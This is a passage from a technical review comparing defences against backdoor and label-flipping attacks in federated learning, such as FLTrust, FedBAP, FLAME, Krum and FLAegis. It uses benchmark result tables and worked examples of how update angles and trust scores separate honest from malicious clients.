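The effectiveness of these defences also varies greatly from one backdoor to another. Yan and colleagues compared FedBAP with earlier defences against three attacks on Fashion-MNIST, with 30% of clients malicious. BadNets used a fixed patch, while A3FL used an optimised trigger, which the attacker adjusts to withstand a model being trained to unlearn it. Yan and colleagues don't explain the third attack, CerP, but the title of its original paper describes it as stealthy and colluding.

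Each cell gives two success rates, based on the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to the target class over the last 20 rounds of training. The first is the highest rate in any of those rounds, called the "best" because it is best for the attacker. The second is the average. FLTrust is a defence that compares updates with one the server computes from clean data.

| Defence | BadNets | A3FL | CerP |
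|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.98% / 99.93% | 99.99% / 99.97% | 100% / 100% |
| Krum | 99.63% / 22.47% | 99.76% / 39.65% | 74.33% / 7.88% |
| FLTrust | 17.38% / 13.41% | 98.53% / 81.43% | 96.45% / 79.85% |
| FLAME | 99.48% / 95.99% | 99.98% / 99.95% | 100% / 100% |
| FLIP | 11.16% / 1.19% | 94.42% / 15.36% | 100% / 100% |
| FedBAP | 1.77% / 0.42% | 0.65% / 0.21% | 0.43% / 0.14% |

FLIP almost eliminated the BadNets backdoor but had no effect on CerP. With FLIP in place, the A3FL backdoor worked only 15% of the time on average, but 94% of the time in at least one round. A server that stopped training in that round would release a model with a highly effective backdoor. Krum has the same problem with BadNets.

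On non-IID CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients malicious, the defences' strengths changed again. FLIP kept BadNets' average success rate to 4.4%, but A3FL succeeded 100% of the time. Krum kept BadNets to 1.3% and A3FL to 10.4%, but LP, an attack that alters only the few layers most important to the backdoor, succeeded 94.0% of the time. Under FLIP, LP succeeded 8.6% of the time.

FLIP's failure against A3FL on CIFAR-10 is understandable, since FLIP was designed only for static patches and A3FL prepares its trigger for the kind of training FLIP uses. FedBAP may do better because it doesn't depend on the trigger's appearance. If the attacker redesigns the patch but leaves it in the same place, FedBAP still trains the model to ignore that place.

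However, Yan and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and there are several reasons for caution:

- When they varied the share of attackers, they set FedBAP's scaling step to 1 for BadNets, 1.5 for LP and 3 for A3FL. A real server wouldn't know which attack it faced. With 40% of clients malicious, the A3FL backdoor tended to return if the step was below 3.
- FedBAP started in round 85 of 100 on Fashion-MNIST, so the last 20 rounds should include four without any defence. The highest success rate would then be far above 1.77%, unless the backdoor hadn't yet taken hold. Perhaps they counted fewer rounds in this table.
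- In the main table for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, four of the "highest" rates are identical to the model's clean accuracy, to two decimal places. One of them is lower than the average it is supposed to exceed. These look like copying errors, so the averages are safer to use.

Factors other than the trigger also vary. Against FLAME, BadNets succeeded 93.4% of the time on non-IID CIFAR-10 but only 3.5% on IID data. LP differs from BadNets in both the trigger and how the attacker trains.

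### BackFed: the same settings for every backdoor

The BackFed benchmark is a useful check because Dao and colleagues, whose results for FedAvg, clipping and FLAME appeared earlier, had no defence of their own to promote. They built it because researchers had been testing backdoors under incompatible conditions, such as different ways of dividing the data, different numbers of attackers and different times when those attackers took part. Some papers also had mistakes in their code. A3FL's published code allowed pixel values that no real picture could have, and the attack became much weaker when Dao and colleagues corrected this. Yan and colleagues consulted that code when writing their own version of A3FL and don't mention the problem, so they may have overstated A3FL's success against FLIP.

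BackFed includes 14 attacks and 17 defences for image and text models. The main CIFAR-10 tests used the same non-IID setup as the earlier comparison of triggers under FedAvg, with 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. Before each attack, the model trained for 300 rounds to adjust to the defence. Attackers poisoned 20 of the 64 images in each batch. All attacks used patches of the same size, and the server had no clean data.

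The table shows average backdoor success over the last 30 rounds of the attack. It includes two defences not yet described. RLR reverses the server's update for any parameter where too few clients agree on the direction of change. BackdoorIndicator trains the shared model on a small extra task with unusual pictures, then uses that task to identify backdoored updates.

| Defence | Fixed pattern | Distributed pattern | Edge-case images | A3FL | IBA |
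|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 100% | 100% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 23.4% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 2.1% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100% |

No defence worked against every trigger, and the triggers that were hardest to stop varied by defence. The fixed pattern was among the easiest backdoors for Krum to stop and among the hardest for BackdoorIndicator. RLR seems to work best overall, but each of the five backdoors reached 100% success at some point during RLR's test. Dao and colleagues conclude that optimised triggers defeat all the detectors they tried, although BackdoorIndicator held one such trigger, A3FL, to 17.2% success.

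The contrast was even sharper on FEMNIST, where the fixed pattern succeeded 0.2% of the time under Krum, edge-case images 96.5% and IBA 100%. A trigger's success also depends on how the attacker delivers it. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern's success rate under Krum rose from 5.1% to 75.8% when the attackers enlarged their updates and sent them in a single round.

The success rates for the two triggers were 0.2% and 100%, so a change of trigger can matter to a defence about as much as a change from a backdoor to label flipping. Testing a defence against one white square therefore reveals little about how it handles other backdoors, and even less about how it handles flipped labels.

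The multi-Krum results suggest why filtering updates fails against the strongest triggers. Dao and colleagues told the server exactly how many updates were malicious in each round, and multi-Krum rejected 82% of those that carried the IBA backdoor, but the trigger still worked every time. Optimised triggers can already make an unpoisoned model misclassify many pictures, and the few malicious updates that got through were evidently enough to make the trigger work on the others.

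Dao and colleagues argue that future defences should make the model itself more robust, as FLIP and FedBAP try to do. But their paper reports no results for FLIP, and BackFed doesn't include FedBAP or FLAIN. Yan and colleagues didn't test FedBAP against IBA, which would be a harder case than A3FL. IBA generates its trigger with a neural network instead of placing a patch, so there may be no single location for FedBAP to find.

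## Defences that check updates against trusted data

FLAIN's server uses its clean pictures once, after training. A server with such pictures can also use them in every round to judge incoming updates. It can test how each update changes the model's accuracy, or compare the update with one it computes from the clean pictures.

### Rejecting updates that lower accuracy

In the simplest check, the server applies one client's update to the shared model, tests the result on a clean validation set, and rejects the update if accuracy falls. Fang and colleagues proposed using a validation set to remove suspicious updates in each round, but Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *FLTrust* that this approach is ineffective in many cases.

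Overall accuracy is a weak test for a targeted flip. In the earlier dog-to-cat experiment, where four of the 20 clients were malicious, a server with 100 validation pictures per class would count about 16 fewer correct answers across all 1,000 pictures and about 20 fewer across the 100 dog pictures. The choice of pictures alone can shift the overall count by about 13 and the dog count by about 5, so only the accuracy on dogs gives a clear warning.

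Neither count helps much in detecting a backdoor. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a sketch classifier with ten clients. When five of them planted a backdoor that worked on 31% of marked drawings, accuracy on clean drawings fell by only 0.54 points. That is about five more errors per 1,000 drawings, or one more for every two classes if the errors are spread evenly. Nguyen and colleagues consider backdoors harder to detect than flipped labels because the model works well until the trigger appears. Marked drawings in the validation set would expose the backdoor, but the server's operator doesn't know what the mark looks like.

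Per-class accuracy is also more useful for checking the shared model than for checking single clients. A client with no dog pictures trains the model only on other classes, which tends to lower the dog score for every picture, so its honest update may reduce accuracy on dogs, as an attack could. If the server tests only the shared model, it won't blame that client, but it won't learn which client caused a real attack either. Perifanis and Pavlidis recommend monitoring every round and keeping earlier versions of the model to return to.

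Yan and colleagues mention two more elaborate checks. FLShield measures how updates affect the loss on each class. CrowdGuard collects feedback from clients and analyses neurons in the hidden layers, where a backdoor may be visible even if accuracy hasn't changed.

### How FLTrust scores an update

Cao and colleagues' own defence, FLTrust, compares updates instead of measuring accuracy. The server collects a small clean root dataset, usually 100 examples in their tests, and trains on it as if it were another client. Each round has the following steps:

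1. The clients train the shared model and send their updates, $\Delta_k$.
2. The server trains the same model on the root dataset to get its own update, $\Delta_0$.
3. It gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the cosine is negative:

$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

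4. It rescales every client's update to the length of its own.
5. It averages the rescaled updates with the trust scores as weights, where $\alpha$ is the server's learning rate:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\alpha}{\sum_j s_j} \sum_k s_k\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\, \Delta_k$$

A client can't gain influence here by claiming to have more data, because the number of examples doesn't enter the formula.

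The server leaves its own update out of the average because the root dataset is small. When Cao and colleagues included the server's update in a test on MNIST, the error rate under an attack designed against FLTrust rose from 6% to 94%. The clients' data is still necessary, since a model trained on the root dataset alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

Replacing negative scores with zero was also essential. Without that step, the error rate was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under every attack. One likely reason is that the method divides by the total score. Scores of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.8 add up to only 0.1, and dividing by such a small total can make the model's next step far too large.

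### What direction and length reveal

In the earlier three-class example, suppose the root dataset contains similar dogs with correct labels, so that the server's errors match an honest client's. A client that labels all its dogs "cat" sends an update 154 degrees from the server's and gets a trust score of zero. A client that adds the trigger to 20% of its dogs and labels those "cat" starts 41 degrees away and scores 0.76. Once the model has learned the trigger, that client scores almost 1. Comparing update directions should therefore detect flipped labels throughout training, but a backdoor mainly while the model is still learning it.

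However, these angles come from the output layer, and FLTrust normally compares updates to the whole model. The 0.41-degree turn measured earlier for a whole ResNet18 update can change a trust score by at most 0.007. FLTrust should therefore detect a single flipped class much more easily if clients train only the output layer.

Rescaling is most useful against model replacement, because an attacker gains no influence by multiplying his update by 100. It helps less against label flipping, which barely changes the length of the whole update. In Cao and colleagues' tests on MNIST, removing rescaling raised the error rate under label flipping from 5% to 6%, while the error rate under an enlarged backdoor was 94% without rescaling.

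FLTrust also lengthens short updates, on the reasoning that these more often come from honest clients. An attacker who keeps an update short to pass as honest could benefit from this, because the server would lengthen it. In the MNIST tests, shortening long updates without lengthening short ones worked almost as well.

### The original results

In 2020, Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets. Malicious clients made up 20% of the total, and every client trained in each round. Label flippers reversed the numbering of all the classes. Backdoor attackers added marked pictures to their data and multiplied their updates by the number of clients. The table shows results for two non-IID datasets with 100 clients. Label flipping is measured by the error rate on clean pictures.

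| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10: error, label flipping | CIFAR-10: backdoor success | Fashion-MNIST: error, label flipping | Fashion-MNIST: backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 21% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| Krum | 56% | 7% | 15% | 3% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 96% | 26% | 85% |
| Median | 45% | 96% | 21% | 5% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 2% | 11% | 2% |

FLTrust had the same error rates under label flipping as with no attack, and the backdoor succeeded at most 3% of the time on each of the six datasets. On non-IID MNIST, backdoor success stayed close to zero even when 95% of clients were malicious.

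Both attacks were fairly easy for FLTrust to defend against. The label flipping was untargeted and raised FedAvg's error rate on CIFAR-10 only from 16% to 21%. The backdoor relied on enlarged updates, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels the enlargement. Zhang and colleagues class FLTrust as a defence against model poisoning. It is the only one of the 17 defences they describe that relies on trusted data instead of a limit on the number of attackers.

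Cao and colleagues also prove that the distance between the trained model and the best possible one stays bounded however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one training step per round, and root and client data drawn from the same distribution. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. For eleven million parameters and 100 root examples, that square root is over 300, so the bound is too loose to be much use for a large network. A model within the bound could also contain a backdoor.

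### Both attacks on a sketch classifier

Perifanis and Pavlidis compared the two attacks more directly in an experiment prepared as a tutorial for an October 2026 summer school in Paris. They tested FLTrust against a targeted label flip and a backdoor with unscaled updates, using the same ten clients for both. The classifier distinguished ten kinds of sketch from Quick, Draw!, a collection of drawings made in an online game.

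The researchers first trained a small image network centrally on 40,000 drawings, and it reached a test accuracy of 97.5%. They then froze the feature extractor and let the clients train only the output layer, which held 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters. Each client had between 1,015 and 1,890 drawings, and the mix of classes varied between clients. The researchers gave the clients drawings that were especially hard for the central model, so that there was still room for it to improve.

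Label flippers relabelled all their circles as donuts. Backdoor attackers added a white 32-pixel pattern to the bottom-right corner of some of their drawings and labelled those "donut". The marked drawings made up 20% of each attacker's training data. Both kinds of attacker otherwise followed the training procedure. For FLTrust, the server kept 100 drawings per class from the central training data as its root dataset.

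The table shows the success rates after 50 rounds, in which every client took part. "Circles relabelled" and "drawings marked" are shares of all the clients' training data.

| Malicious clients | Circles relabelled | Flip: FedAvg | Flip: FLTrust | Drawings marked | Backdoor: FedAvg | Backdoor: FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0% | 0.42% | 0.47% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 2.0% | 0.73% | 0.62% |
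| 3 | 64.3% | 12.60% | 0.80% | 6.8% | 21.87% | 1.76% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 10.0% | 31.27% | 4.02% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.80% | 97.80% | 20.0% | 54.71% | 50.20% |

With three malicious clients, FLTrust almost completely stopped label flipping. The attack's success rate differed from the rate without an attack by 0.2 points, or one of the 500 circle drawings in the test. Clean accuracy was 97.64%, compared with 96.48% under FedAvg. FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate by more than 90%, but it remained above the rate without an attack.

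The result for five label flippers is not evidence for or against FLTrust, because the attack also failed under FedAvg. Perifanis and Pavlidis chose a new set of malicious clients for each row. The earlier three held 64.3% of the circles. The five held half of all the training data but only 21.4% of the circles, so honest clients still supplied most of them. The backdoor didn't depend on any one class, so it grew stronger as the total number of marked drawings rose.

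Even the three label flippers did less damage under FedAvg than the earlier calculation suggests. When 64.3% of circles are labelled "donut", a model that can't tell these circles from the rest should eventually classify nearly all of them as donuts, but only 12.60% changed. Training may have ended too early, since the rate was still rising slowly. The clients' circles were also unusually hard to recognise, while the test circles were more typical, and the central model had already trained on 403 of the 500.

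### How the trust scores limited the attackers

FLTrust never excluded a malicious client in this experiment, because all ten clients received positive scores in every round. Honest clients' scores averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, or about 65 to 67 degrees from the server's update. Malicious clients' scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.29.

The same ten clients had an average score of 0.38 when all were honest, 0.23 when all flipped labels and 0.25 when all planted the backdoor. Unusual data can't explain the whole difference, though it could explain a low score for a few clients.

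With three label flippers, FLTrust's lower scores for the malicious clients cut their share of the total weight from 34.3% under FedAvg to 19.0%. If each client's influence over circles changed in proportion, the malicious clients' effective share of the circles fell from 64% to about 45%. Correctly labelled circles would then have slightly more influence than mislabelled ones, so the model should still classify most circles correctly.

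The weights explain less of the backdoor result. With three and five attackers, FLTrust reduced the malicious share of the weight to 18.2% and 26.6%, equivalent to marking only 3.6% and 5.3% of the training drawings. A straight line between the FedAvg results gives success rates of about 8% and 15% at those levels, but the measured rates were 1.76% and 4.02%. Perifanis and Pavlidis suggest that rescaling also helped, because it stops malicious updates from gaining influence by being longer than honest ones. That is plausible, although the straight line may also overestimate the success rates at those levels.

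In the runs with three malicious clients, the backdoor attackers scored an average of 0.219 and the label flippers 0.227, with a similar number of false labels in each attack (843 and 888). The backdoor attackers might have been expected to score higher, since backdoors leave a fainter trace. The frozen feature extractor probably kept the backdoor visible. It had never been trained to detect the white pattern, so the output layer learned the trigger slowly and the attackers' errors stayed large. If the clients had trained the whole network, the model might have learned the trigger within a few rounds, and the attackers' scores would have risen.

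With five attackers, the backdoor's success rate under FLTrust also rose from 3.00% to 4.02% over the last ten rounds, so longer training could have made the backdoor more effective.

When every client was malicious, the trust scores gave no protection. FLTrust divides by the total score, so if all the scores fall by the same proportion, the weighted average stays the same. The scores also remained above zero because most of each malicious client's data was clean. Label flipping passed 80% success in round 9, compared with round 7 under FedAvg, and ended at the same rate.

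Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Their attackers didn't adapt to the defence and used a simple fixed trigger, whereas Yan and colleagues found that optimised triggers often defeated FLTrust. Training only the output layer also made both attacks easier to detect than they might be in a full network. The experiment shows that one defence can weaken both attacks under these conditions, but it includes only one test of FLTrust against a partly successful label flip.

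### The dispute over root data

FLTrust needs clean data on the server, which federated learning usually doesn't require. *FLIP* criticises other defences for needing many clean samples there, which it says "violates the essence of FL". The same objection applies to FLTrust if it needs more than 100 examples to represent the clients' data.

Cao and colleagues reply that a company can produce such a small dataset itself. Google, for example, has asked employees to type on Gboard to create data for next-word prediction, and a company training a digit classifier could pay people to label some digits. Perifanis and Pavlidis add that many companies train a model centrally before they start federated learning, so they can keep some of the training data as a root dataset.

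These replies are convincing about the cost of root data, but less convincing about whether the data is representative. Google's employees may not write like Gboard's users, and old training data may not include what users photograph today. A malicious employee could also poison the root dataset, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. FL-Defender avoids these problems because it needs no root data, but it relies on most clients being honest.

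Cao and colleagues tested biased root datasets by drawing a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class. An unbiased dataset has 10% from each class. In the table, MNIST is IID and CIFAR-10 is non-IID.

| Share from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: error, no attack | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| MNIST: error, label flipping | 4% | 4% | 5% | 78% |
| MNIST: backdoor success | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
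| CIFAR-10: error, no attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10: error, label flipping | 18% | 20% | 24% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10: backdoor success | 2% | 3% | 4% | 0% |

FLTrust tolerated a moderate bias well. At 80% on MNIST, it still stopped the backdoor but no longer stopped label flipping. The backdoor attackers had enlarged their updates, and rescaling cancels that whatever classes the root dataset contains. FLTrust depends on direction to stop label flippers, and the direction of the server's update is only useful if the root data covers the affected classes. (The zero for CIFAR-10 at 80% isn't a success, because the model was then no better than random guessing.)

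A targeted flip could exploit a root dataset skewed towards the target class. In an extreme version of the three-class example, the root dataset contains only cats, and the model gives a cat probabilities of 0.2 for dog, 0.7 for cat and 0.1 for plane. The server's errors are (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), so its update lowers the model's dog score and raises its cat score. An honest client training on dogs does the opposite and gets a trust score of zero, while a client that labels its dogs as cats gets 0.98. These trust scores are exact only for the biases of the output layer, but comparing the weights would also favour the malicious client if cats and dogs share some features.

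A root dataset that lacks the source class can make FLTrust favour a label flipper over honest clients, but a backdoor attacker wouldn't gain the same advantage. If he marks only 20% of his dogs, the correctly labelled ones still dominate his update, so his dogs score zero, as the honest client's do.

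## The costs of guarding against both attacks at once

A label flipper's update can point in almost the opposite direction to an honest client's, while a backdoored update may differ only slightly. To stop both, a server has to make its test strict enough to detect the smaller difference, and the test then starts to reject honest clients' updates. The server can also run several defences in sequence, but one defence may remove information that the next one needs.

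### Where to put the cut-off

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a server measures the angle between each client's output-layer update and the centre of the group. Honest clients' angles follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 degrees and a standard deviation of 12. In the earlier examples, a client that relabelled all its dogs was 154 degrees from an honest client, while a backdoor client started at 41 degrees and ended at 4.

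A cut-off at 90 degrees rejects the label flipper's update and fewer than one in ten million honest updates. A cut-off at 40 degrees also rejects the early backdoor at 41 degrees, along with about 11% of honest clients. This stricter cut-off still accepts the learned backdoor, whose update, at 4 degrees, is closer to the centre than 96% of honest ones.

Attackers' data varies too, so their angles would spread out. The table is based on the assumption that attackers' and honest clients' angles have the same standard deviation.

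| Cut-off | Honest clients rejected | Label flippers rejected | Early backdoors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | almost none | almost all | almost none |
| 40° | 11% | almost all | 53% |
| 26° | 47% | almost all | 89% |

The server has to reject nearly half of its honest clients to reject nine in ten early backdoors. Rejecting honest clients also gives any attacker who gets through a larger share of the average. If 4 of 20 clients send the learned backdoor at 4 degrees, their share rises from 20% to 22% with the cut-off at 40 degrees, and to 32% with the cut-off at 26 degrees.

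Real honest clients can differ much more than this. In the sketch experiment with FLTrust, their updates averaged 65 to 67 degrees from the server's, and malicious ones averaged roughly 73 to 81. Any cut-off between groups that close together would misclassify many clients, which is a good reason to weight clients by their scores instead of accepting or rejecting them.

A fixed cut-off can also cause problems if attackers alternate between honest and poisoned updates, as in the "on-off" label flipping that Li and colleagues describe. *EnCAgg* argues that fixed cut-offs misjudge clients when the number of active attackers changes from round to round.

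EnCAgg resets its clustering threshold every round. The server knows that a few clients are honest, and it uses the distance between the updates from two of them to decide how close updates must be to belong to the same cluster. It then generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest cluster to connect it to honest clients that the first clustering left out. The drawback is that someone must first verify that at least two clients are honest.

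EnCAgg's bridges could also let in a backdoor. An early backdoored update may be about as far out as the unusual honest updates the bridges are meant to recover, so a bridge could reach it too. EnCAgg's threat model covers attackers who alter their updates but not their training data, so it excludes label flipping and backdoors planted only through data.

### Filter first, add noise last

Layered defences use separate steps for different traces of an attack, so they don't rely on a single threshold. FLAME filters clients by the direction of their updates, clips the updates that remain, and adds noise to their average. Adding the noise before filtering would blur the angles that the filter measures.

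To see how much, suppose every client adds random noise to its own update, as in local differential privacy. In a layer with thousands of parameters, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular to one another and to the updates. If the noise is $r$ times as long as the update, the cosine between two clients shrinks to

$$\cos\theta_{\text{noisy}} \approx \frac{\cos\theta}{1+r^2}$$

The table applies this to the angles from the dog example, starting with two honest clients that agree perfectly.

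| Noise length relative to the update | Two honest clients | Honest client and label flipper | Honest client and early backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 154° | 41° |
| 1 | 60° | 117° | 68° |
| 3 | 84° | 95° | 86° |

When clients add noise as large as their updates, the label flipper still stands out by 57 degrees, but the backdoor attacker's margin falls from 41 degrees to 8. A backdoor attacker who skips the noise is even harder to detect, because his update is about 58 degrees from an honest client's, slightly less than the angle between two honest clients' updates.

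FLAME avoids this because the server adds the noise after averaging. All clients start the next round from the same noisy model, so the noise cancels when the server subtracts that model to get their updates.

DeepSight, another layered backdoor defence, filters clients by using their updates to infer information about their training labels. According to Zhang and colleagues in *SoK*, the server counts how many output neurons changed substantially in each client's model. A client that trains heavily on one backdoor changes fewer of these neurons than a client with varied data. The server clusters similar clients and decides which clusters to remove based on how many suspicious models each contains.

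The next layer clips the updates that pass the filter. An attacker can get through by marking fewer pictures, but this weakens the backdoor, and clipping stops the attacker from making up for it by enlarging the update.

This split between filtering and clipping doesn't carry over to label flipping. A client that relabels its dog images as cats still trains on every other class, and its false labels produce large changes at both the dog and cat neurons. DeepSight should therefore rate its data about as varied as an honest client's. Clipping wouldn't help either, because the client's update is of ordinary length. A layered system can therefore defend against several kinds of backdoor and still do almost nothing to stop label flipping.

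### FLAegis with and without its layers

FLAegis combines a filter with a robust aggregation rule, and its designers measured what each part contributes. Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025), in *FLAegis*, use the following steps:

1. The server divides the range of the model's weights into 45 equal bands and replaces each weight with the symbol for its band. This technique, called SAX, ignores small differences within a band and exaggerates those that cross a boundary.
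2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients from these symbols.
3. It applies spectral clustering, which can infer the number of groups from the data. If it finds more than one, it splits the clients into two groups with k-means and drops the smaller.
4. For each parameter, it uses a fast Fourier transform (FFT) to estimate how the remaining clients' values are distributed, and takes the most common value instead of the average.

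The tests used FEMNIST handwriting data with 62 classes, split among 50 clients with non-IID data, all of which trained in each of 50 rounds. The attacks were label flipping and five kinds of untargeted model poisoning. In the min-max attack, malicious clients push their updates as far off course as possible while staying within a normal distance of the other clients' updates. In the mimic attack, they all copy one honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence.

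The table shows results with 40% of clients malicious. "Detection" is the share of all clients, honest and malicious, that the filter classified correctly.

| | Label flipping | Min-max | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with SAX | 100% | 97.2% | 82.2% |
| Detection without SAX | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Accuracy, full system | 83.9% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy without SAX | 83.1% | 77.5% | 83.3% |
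| Accuracy without FFT | 84.9% | 83.9% | 59.2% |

The SAX layer improved detection of the min-max attack but made mimic attackers harder to detect. Adding the FFT layer reversed most of that loss, raising accuracy under the mimic attack from 59.2% to 81.5%. The system still handled the mimic attack better with FFT and no SAX than with both layers.

The second layer, FFT, is unnecessary when the first layer, the filter, works perfectly. Under label flipping, the filter identified every malicious client at every share tested from 10% to 40%, and FFT then lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Those losses are small, given that accuracy without FFT varied by 0.8 points when Mármol Campos and colleagues in effect ran the same experiment six times with no attackers. But under label flipping, FFT lowered accuracy every time.

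In those runs without attackers, the filter also wrongly rejected 18% to 24% of clients. The full system's accuracy was 83.2% to 83.6%, about one point below plain FedAvg's 84.5%. Accuracy on the rejected clients' own handwriting might have fallen further, but the overall figure doesn't measure that separately.

Overall accuracy also can't show how well FLAegis protects one class. With 62 classes, a model could lose most of its accuracy on a single letter and still score well overall. Mármol Campos and colleagues say they study attacks meant to reduce accuracy broadly. In one place they describe label flipping as changing one class into another, but in a diagram they describe it as altering labels at random.

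The FLAegis paper did not test backdoors, and it is unclear from the method's steps whether it would stop them. If honest clients barely change a parameter, their values would cluster and form the most common value, which should keep a backdoor out. But if honest clients disagree widely, four attackers who send nearly identical values might form a higher peak in the distribution than sixteen honest clients with scattered values, whereas an average would give those four only a fifth of the influence.

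### Letting groups of clients compete

Another kind of layering checks whole groups of clients instead of single updates. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026) build *Resilient Federated Chain* on a blockchain system that divides clients into separate pools. Each pool trains a candidate model, and the network adopts the one with the highest accuracy on a public validation set. Their version also allows a robust aggregation rule within each pool and a different test for choosing the winner. They report that it improved robustness in experiments with both untargeted attacks and backdoors.

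The pools help because some may contain no attackers. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the network randomly divides all 100 into ten pools of ten, about a third of the pools are clean on average. A pool with several label flippers should score worse than a clean one and lose the competition.

Accuracy is a poor way to choose between a clean model and a backdoored one, since both classify ordinary pictures well. García-Márquez and colleagues made the test replaceable because they recognise that some attacks can get past selection by accuracy. An attacker who uses model replacement might even benefit from the pools. He needs to outweigh only nine other clients, and if his pool wins, its model becomes the shared model. The competition also wastes honest clients' work, because the network uses the updates of only one pool in ten.

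### 15 attacks against 17 defences

In the *SoK* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested every pairing of 15 attacks and 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data and two training algorithms, for a total of 2,040 settings. All clients took part in every round.

Averaged over the defences, targeted label flipping succeeded 26.6% of the time on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10. The BadNets backdoor, which relies only on images containing a trigger, succeeded 73.3% of the time on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10. These averages don't show how well each attack worked without a defence, so they don't show whether the defences were better at stopping label flipping. The 9.1% on CIFAR-10 could be mostly ordinary confusion between two classes.

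On MNIST, the distribution of data across clients had a clearer effect on the backdoor attack, BadNets, than on label flipping. BadNets succeeded 50% to 63% of the time with IID data, depending on the training algorithm, and about 90% of the time with non-IID data. Label flipping's success rate rose from 21% with IID data to 39% with non-IID data under one algorithm, but fell from 26% to 21% under the other. On CIFAR-10, non-IID data made BadNets slightly more successful and label flipping less successful.

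The next table covers individual defences. Its first column pools label flipping with six backdoors, so it mostly measures protection against backdoors. The other columns show accuracy under eight attacks that tamper with updates. Most of these attacks are meant to ruin the whole model.

| Aggregation rule | Success of data attacks, MNIST | Accuracy under update attacks, MNIST | Accuracy under update attacks, CIFAR-10 |
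|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.7% | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Norm clipping | 75.6% | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| Krum | 29.1% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSight | 35.7% | 66.3% | 52.9% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 92.0% | 72.0% |

Krum and multi-Krum more than halved the success of the data attacks on MNIST. Under the update attacks, they were less accurate than a plain average on MNIST but more accurate on CIFAR-10. Norm clipping improved accuracy under the update attacks on both datasets but barely affected the data attacks on MNIST. FLAME did fairly well in all three cases, and FLTrust did best in all three, using clean data on the server.

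Zhang and colleagues also combine accuracy and attack success into one score. They divide accuracy under attack by accuracy without an attack, then add the share of attacks that failed, so a perfect defence scores 2. Only FLAME and multi-Krum reached about 1.75 for data attacks. With non-IID data, the best defences scored around 1.6. A model could get that score by keeping 95% of its accuracy while 35% of attacks succeeded. They conclude that almost no robust defence against either family of attack exists for non-IID clients.

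### Both attacks in the same round

Each *SoK* setting pairs one attack with one defence, and Mármol Campos and colleagues also report their attacks separately. An attacker who controls several clients could use some to flip labels and others to plant a backdoor, and the two attacks may affect each other.

Label flippers could act as decoys for backdoor clients. Suppose 12 of 20 clients are honest, 4 relabel dogs as cats, and 4 are beginning to plant a backdoor. Without the flippers, a server that splits clients into two clusters might separate the backdoor clients, whose updates are 41 degrees from the honest ones, because the honest clients closely agree. With the flippers, whose updates are 154 degrees from the honest ones, the best two-way split puts the flippers in one cluster and everyone else in the other. The server drops the flippers, and the backdoor clients' share of the average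 rises from 20% to 25%. FLAME's filter should be less vulnerable because it drops every client outside the majority cluster, however many other groups there are.

The attacks can also interact within the model if they involve the same classes. The dog picture in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for plane. If flipped labels make up 20% of the dogs and the model absorbs them fully, these become 0.56, 0.36 and 0.08. Honest clients now have a larger error to correct. The average output errors are then:

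| Client | Dog neuron | Cat neuron | Plane neuron | Angle from honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.44 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0° |
| Labels all dogs "cat" | 0.56 | −0.64 | 0.08 | 164° |
| Marks 20% of dogs and labels those "cat" | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 9° |

Before the model had learned the trigger, the backdoor client's update was 41 degrees from an honest client's. Label flipping brought it within 9 degrees and made the label-flipping clients slightly easier to spot. Flipping the labels of dog images would not similarly hide a backdoor that made the model classify cars as planes.

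A defence against one attack can make the other more successful, even when the two happen separately. Rejecting updates by distance seems to have this effect. In the earlier experiments, Krum blocked an enlarged backdoor, but the closely related multi-Krum made dog-to-cat flipping more successful than it was under FedAvg.

### Updates that the server cannot see

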